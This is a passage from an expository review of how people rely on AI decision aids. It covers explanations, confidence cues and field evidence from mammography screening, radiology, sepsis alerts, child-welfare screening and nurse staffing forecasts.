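*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), provides a direct test of a closely related idea. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the effort of solving the problem and the risk of simply accepting it. A simplified version of their argument shows when checking is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that the AI is wrong, L the loss from an error, s the cost of solving the problem alone, and k the cost of checking the explanation. If checking always reveals an error, and the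 person then solves the problem correctly, the expected costs are:

- accept the answer: pL
- solve the problem alone: s
- check the explanation, and solve the problem only if it fails: k + ps

Checking is the best choice when k is below both (1 − p)s and p(L − s). This requires an explanation that is much easier to check than the problem is to solve, and errors that are common or serious enough to justify the effort.

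The next table applies this to mazes, with an AI that is wrong 20% of the time and each error counted as 200 seconds of work. The times are invented. Solving takes 5 seconds for the easy maze and 60 for the hard one. Checking a highlighted path takes 4 seconds on the easy maze and 10 on the hard one, and following written directions takes 50.

| Task and explanation | Accept | Solve alone | Check first |
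|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, highlighted path | 40 seconds | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Hard maze, highlighted path | 40 seconds | 60 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Hard maze, written directions | 40 seconds | 60 seconds | 62 seconds |

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran experiments in which a total of 731 people chose which of four exits a maze led to, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. As expected, highlighting the AI's path reduced over-reliance only on large mazes, not on small or medium ones, and written directions such as "left, up, right" were no better than no explanation. On large mazes, highlighting also made people more accurate. People accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

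In a group of 15 people whose display turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer. The group was small, but the result suggests that people can avoid over-relying on an AI when its mistake is obvious.

The mazes were an ideal case because every wrong answer came with a path through a wall, so anyone who checked the path would find the mistake. Few real explanations expose errors so reliably. A list of influential measurements, for example, is quick to read but rarely reveals a mistake. An explanation therefore has to reveal errors as well as be quick to check.

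This account explains much of the evidence. Highlighted words don't save much work on a short review, since Bansal and colleagues' participants could read and judge the whole review in about 17 seconds. Input weights for an income prediction give people nothing to check the prediction against. A trivia player can compare a cited clue with the question, and participants in the Mars task could look at the charts that the explanation named. The account may also explain why 64% of Warren and colleagues' participants opened both documents for every claim, while most people in Kim and colleagues' experiment never followed a link. Warren and colleagues' documents opened beside the verdict with a single click.

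The idea that explanations help when they make advice easier to check doesn't account for every result. In the vehicle experiment, a chart that revealed each of the software's mistakes still didn't help students reject bad advice. The idea also doesn't predict that a language model's reasons would help with logic questions when an expert's did not, unless the model's reasons were easier to check. Cohen and colleagues did not measure whether they were.

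In this model, a confidence cue gives the operator an estimate of p, which shows whether a case is worth checking, while an explanation can lower k, the time a check takes. If p falls from 20% to 2% on the hard maze, accepting the answer loses an average of only 4 seconds, so even a 10-second check wastes time. Bansal and colleagues tried to combine the two with adaptive explanations, which gave more detail when the AI was unsure, but their highlights did little to make checking easier.

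### Debugging, appeal and accountability

A confidence figure can't serve some purposes. Fok and Weld limit their argument to decisions about single cases, and treat debugging and auditing a model as separate uses of explanations. The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk could have been highly confident and usually correct about patients who received the normal care. To notice the problem, a developer would need to see that asthma was lowering the predicted risk.

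An explanation's faithfulness matters much more to a developer fixing a model than to someone making a single decision. A maze player can check the AI's path without knowing how the AI found it, so Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant there. But a developer who sees a plausible but false account of what the model did may fix the wrong fault or conclude that there isn't one.

People affected by a decision may also want to challenge it. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application with 92% confidence that the applicant would default. The figure gives the applicant nothing to dispute. A counterfactual such as "with an income of $42,000, the model would have approved the loan" could reveal that someone had mistyped the applicant's income as $24,000. Alufaisan and colleagues describe European Union rules as requiring a "right to explanation" for algorithms whose decisions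 significantly affect people.

Accountability also requires more than a record of the system's confidence. A court or regulator investigating the rejection may need to know whether the model used information it shouldn't have, such as an applicant's race or something closely linked to it. The bank could keep an explanation for this purpose without showing it to the loan officer, since it might only make the officer more likely to accept the model's advice.

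An unfaithful explanation could be especially harmful in an appeal. If it gave the applicant's income as the reason when the model had mainly relied on their postcode, the applicant could correct the income, apply again and be rejected for the same undisclosed reason.

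## Evidence from hospitals and public services

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online workers, who lost only a few cents or points when they made mistakes. Studies of professionals at work involve higher stakes, but they rarely test one change at a time. A hospital that introduces a risk score usually also changes who reads each case and what staff do next. If results improve, the cause may be the score, the new procedure or both.

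### Sorting mammograms by risk

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's breast screening programme. The randomised MASAI trial tested whether an AI risk score could identify which mammograms need a second reader. Researchers assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) explains how the trial used the scores to decide which mammograms got a second reader.

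A commercial system called Transpara gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also flagged roughly the top 1% as extra high risk, and radiologists had instructions to call the women back for tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The table covers about the first 40,000 women in the AI group, leaving out 306 whose mammograms the software failed to score.

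| Risk score | Readers | Mammograms | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10, not flagged | Two | 2,385 | 72 | 30 |
| 10, flagged as extra high risk | Two | 490 | 136 | 278 |

More than half of the cancers were in the 1.2% of mammograms that the software flagged. However, the radiologists could see the scores and may have looked harder at high-scoring images. The table also leaves out any cancers they missed. In earlier studies of the same software, only 45% of the cancers that appeared between screenings had a score of 10.

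*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. This difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer such cancers to 18% more. The trial met its main aim, which was to show that AI support did not increase these cancers by more than 20%.

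The detection rate is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the cancers that appeared between screenings. The published rates imply about 82 cancers between screenings with AI and 93 without:

with AI: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

without AI: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

AI-supported screening therefore found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared later. Even if the number appearing later had not fallen, the detection rate would have risen to 338 / (338 + 93) = 78%. Many of the extra cancers might have taken more than two years to cause symptoms, and some might never have caused any. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, and that the least aggressive kind of non-invasive cancer was no more common. This suggests that many of the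 extra diagnoses were useful, but it will take longer to learn how many women benefited.

The saving in work is much clearer. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group. At the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, that would save about 970 hours. Nearly all of the saving comes from giving most mammograms one reader instead of two.

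The trial tested a whole system rather than the score alone. Radiologists saw the score before they read each image, and for scores of 8 to 10 they could then turn on marks around suspicious areas. Lång and colleagues showed the score because they expected it to make radiologists more cautious about calling back low-risk women and more alert to cancer in high-risk ones. The result is consistent with that, since radiologists in the AI group detected 76 more cancers and raised only seven more false alarms. But no group of radiologists used the AI sorting without seeing the scores, so the trial can't show how much the display contributed.

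### Probabilities and patient history

An experiment with 227 professional radiologists came closer to isolating the signal's effect. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had the radiologists assess past patients' chest X-rays with four sets of information: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with an AI's probability for each medical condition, the X-ray with the patient's history, or all three. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Unlike a context cue, the history was information the AI had not used.

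The researchers measured error as the gap between a radiologist's stated probability and the verdict of five specialists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see the AI's probabilities, their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's, but their average error did not fall significantly. Seeing the patient history reduced their average error by 4%, although part of that gain may be because the five specialists had read the history too.

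The average combines two opposite effects. The AI's probabilities improved radiologists' assessments when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but made them worse when it was unsure. In principle, radiologists could avoid this harm by ignoring the AI when it is unsure.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm to the way radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own judgment. The radiologists gave the prediction too little weight, which alone would only have reduced the AI's benefit, since their estimates would still have moved in the right direction. But they also treated the prediction as independent of their own judgment, although both were based on the same X-ray.

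An invented example shows how this can turn an unsure prediction into a wrong decision. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. After looking at the X-ray, the radiologist puts the chance at 20%, and the AI puts it at 40%. If these were independent pieces of evidence, Bayes' rule would combine them by multiplying the two odds and dividing by the odds for an average patient:

(20/80) × (40/60) / (10/90) = 1.5, or a probability of 60%

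But if the radiologist and the AI are both judging from the same shadow, and the AI has already taken into account everything the radiologist saw, the right estimate is still 40%. A radiologist who treated the two opinions as independent and combined them would order treatment for a patient who probably doesn't need it, even though neither opinion put the probability above 50%.

The potential gain from combining the two opinions was also limited. The researchers estimate that an ideal combination would be more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, compared with 78% for the AI alone. They conclude that either the AI or an unaided radiologist should decide most cases, and that few should go to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction.

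This design separates the effect of showing the AI's probability from the effect of changes in procedure, which the Swedish trial couldn't do. But a probability conveys both the AI's advice and its confidence, and no group saw the advice without the confidence, so the design can't separate the effects of those two.

Radiologists may give an AI more weight after working with it for years. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists at a large academic health system whose software checks scans for blood clots in the lungs. When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and displays an orange alert, with a heat map over the suspicious area. Radiologists rejected 30% of these detections in the first year and 12% by the second.

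The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. It's unclear which, because the study measured agreement between the radiologist and the AI rather than whether either was correct. Patients' death rates stayed about the same after the software arrived, which is mildly reassuring. The alert, the heat map and the new queue arrived together, so the results don't show the effect of each one separately. Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of the AI's detections, while others rejected almost none.

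### A sepsis alert and the response to it

An alert can only help if staff respond to it in time, and they often did with TREWS, the Johns Hopkins sepsis system. Henry and colleagues report that it screened 469,419 hospital visits over two years at five hospitals and produced 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, 53% of them within an hour and 73% within three. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

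Staff at one health system mostly left the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts unacknowledged, and the model did much worse in an outside evaluation. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that it caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were right. Staff may simply have been more willing to answer alerts that were right more often. Mirugwe also credits the nurses and intensive-care doctors who helped design TREWS, but notes that the two systems differ in training data, definitions of sepsis and hospital support.

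Patients seem to have done better when clinicians responded to TREWS quickly. According to the same intensive-care review, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they didn't. Another review, *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis*, reports that the system got antibiotics to patients 1.85 hours sooner.

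However, this comparison doesn't measure the effect of the alert itself, because both groups of patients had one. Clinicians may respond faster when the ward is quiet or the signs of sepsis are obvious, and either could affect survival. Mirugwe calls the study a trial, but *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* classes it as a cohort study, in which researchers observe patients without assigning them to groups.

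That review also describes a randomised trial in Thailand that compared a machine-learning alert with ordinary care. With the alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% without it. This is better evidence that an alert speeds up treatment, although faster treatment does not necessarily improve survival. Only three of the 11 studies in the review examined what happened in real care, rather than just the model's accuracy.

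Clinicians describing what they needed to know talked more about evidence for the system than about its calculations. Henry and colleagues interviewed TREWS users, who said they came to trust the system through experience, expert endorsement and evidence of validation. As described earlier, one user asked about the patients in the validation study, and Duke's nurses worried about nearly empty records. Staff training could cover the validation patients, but a warning about missing results has to appear with each alert.

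### When the score is wrong

Staff who have their own information about a case may notice when a score is wrong, even if nothing on the screen warns them. Call screeners at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. They see a model's score from 1 to 20, which uses county records to estimate the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. By default, the county investigates reports with the highest scores, and screeners need a supervisor's approval to decide otherwise.

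*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used a software fault to study how screeners respond to wrong scores. The software had miscalculated some of the model's inputs, so the score on the screen was sometimes too high or too low. The researchers later calculated the correct scores.

The screeners' decisions changed after the county introduced the tool, so they took the scores into account. But they were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval.

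The fault resembled an experiment because it changed the displayed score without changing anything about the family. The study therefore gives better evidence of how staff respond to errors in a score than a simple before-and-after comparison would. But it doesn't isolate the benefit of showing a score, because nobody randomly assigned screeners to work with or without one. A correctly calculated score can also be wrong about a particular child, and the county may never learn what happened in families it didn't investigate.

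The screeners' other information probably explains much of the result. They heard the caller's allegations, which the model did not use, and could look up family records. The records that the model also used served as context cues, as the weather did in the Mars task. A screener who saw only the number could not have noticed the fault.

### Reading uncertainty in a staffing forecast

Professionals can also misread a signal that designers consider simple. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a planning tool with 16 staff at a hospital (12 ward managers or their assistants and four nurses). The tool forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent.

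Each participant used three versions. One showed the forecast as a line, another added a shaded band to show the range of likely values, and the third also showed how accurate earlier forecasts had been. A note on the screen explained that a wider band meant more uncertainty. In the first three rows of the table, 1 means that participants named all the right days and no wrong ones.

| Measure | Line only | Line and band | Band and past accuracy |
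|---|---|---|---|
| Finding days that needed action | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Finding the least certain days for absences | Not asked | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Finding the most certain days for care needs | Not asked | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Confidence in their decisions, from 1 to 7 | 5.00 | 3.94 | 4.44 |

Participants easily found the days that needed action, which the screen marked directly. But they often looked for uncertainty where the band was highest or lowest instead of where it was widest. Some couldn't see how to use the uncertainty. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty??" Another suggested planning for spare staff on days when absences were hard to predict.

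The band significantly reduced people's confidence in their decisions, but most couldn't identify the days on which they should have been less sure. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest replacing the band with something easier to read, such as coloured risk categories or a written warning. Ward managers might find the warning more useful still if it recommended an action, such as keeping an extra nurse on call.

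The same participants also reviewed six suggested changes to a shift plan, with and without a short reason for each. They generally liked the reasons, but accepted about 4.5 of the six suggestions either way. Eye tracking showed that they spent 65% of their time on the shift plan when they had reasons and 73% when they didn't. Like the fact-checkers who opened fewer documents when they had an explanation, they may have let the reasons replace some of their own checking.

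This study does isolate the parts of the display, because the same people used each version. But it had only 16 participants, and it measured how well they understood the forecasts rather than whether they staffed the ward better. The researchers also drew the bands by hand to suit the questions. The results can help designers avoid a misleading display, but they are weak evidence about how uncertainty affects real staffing decisions.

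### Why results differ from the laboratory

Wilson, Natali and colleagues, in *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, found comparatively few prospective studies of clinical AI in realistic workflows. Laboratory results may not carry over to clinical practice, and the reason is not always that amateurs are worse at the task.

Expertise helps because a professional is more likely to have a better answer when the AI's is doubtful. But the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment still combined their opinion with the AI's incorrectly. The artificial setting doesn't easily explain that result, because the participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients, and paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference.

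Professionals also have information that laboratory participants lack. A child-welfare screener talks to the caller, and an emergency physician can examine the patient, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes as the AI. This advantage is smaller in tasks such as mammography, where the radiologist and the AI mostly look at the same image.

However, people usually get worse feedback at work than in experiments. Li and Steyvers' participants found out immediately whether each answer was right. If a radiologist reads 5,000 mammograms a year, about eight of those women might develop cancer between screenings, based on the rate in the trial's AI group. The radiologist would learn of these cancers months or years later, if at all.

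Radiologists can also learn how often they were wrong to agree with the AI much faster than how often they were wrong to disagree, because women who are called back have tests that soon show whether they have cancer, while dismissing the AI's warning leads to no such tests. Hernström and colleagues suggest that feedback from women who were called back may have helped radiologists learn to use the AI. The increase in cancers found was 20% among the first 80,000 women in the trial and 29% overall, though chance could also explain a difference of that size.

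Workload changes what a signal is useful for. The radiologists in the X-ray experiment had no time limit and spent an average of 2.8 minutes on each patient. A screening radiologist who reads 50 mammograms an hour has 72 seconds for each. Someone with so little time may benefit more from a signal that shows which cases need a second look than from one that must be weighed carefully in every case. The largest gain in the Swedish trial came from the first kind of signal. Laboratory studies that give people a single task and measure only their accuracy would not detect this gain.

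Finally, professionals are responsible for the outcome. The patients in the X-ray experiment had already received their diagnoses, so a mistake could not harm them or lead to a lawsuit. At work, a doctor who wrongly rejects an AI's warning may have to explain why, and this gives doctors a reason to accept even warnings that are probably false. Responsibility can also make people more sceptical, as it did for some of the ward managers, who worried about what a bad forecast could do to patients. None of these studies varied liability, so we can't tell from them which effect is stronger. The Swedish radiologists, at least, used their own judgement. They were told to call back nearly every woman in the extra-high-risk group, but decided that 61% of these women did not need further tests.
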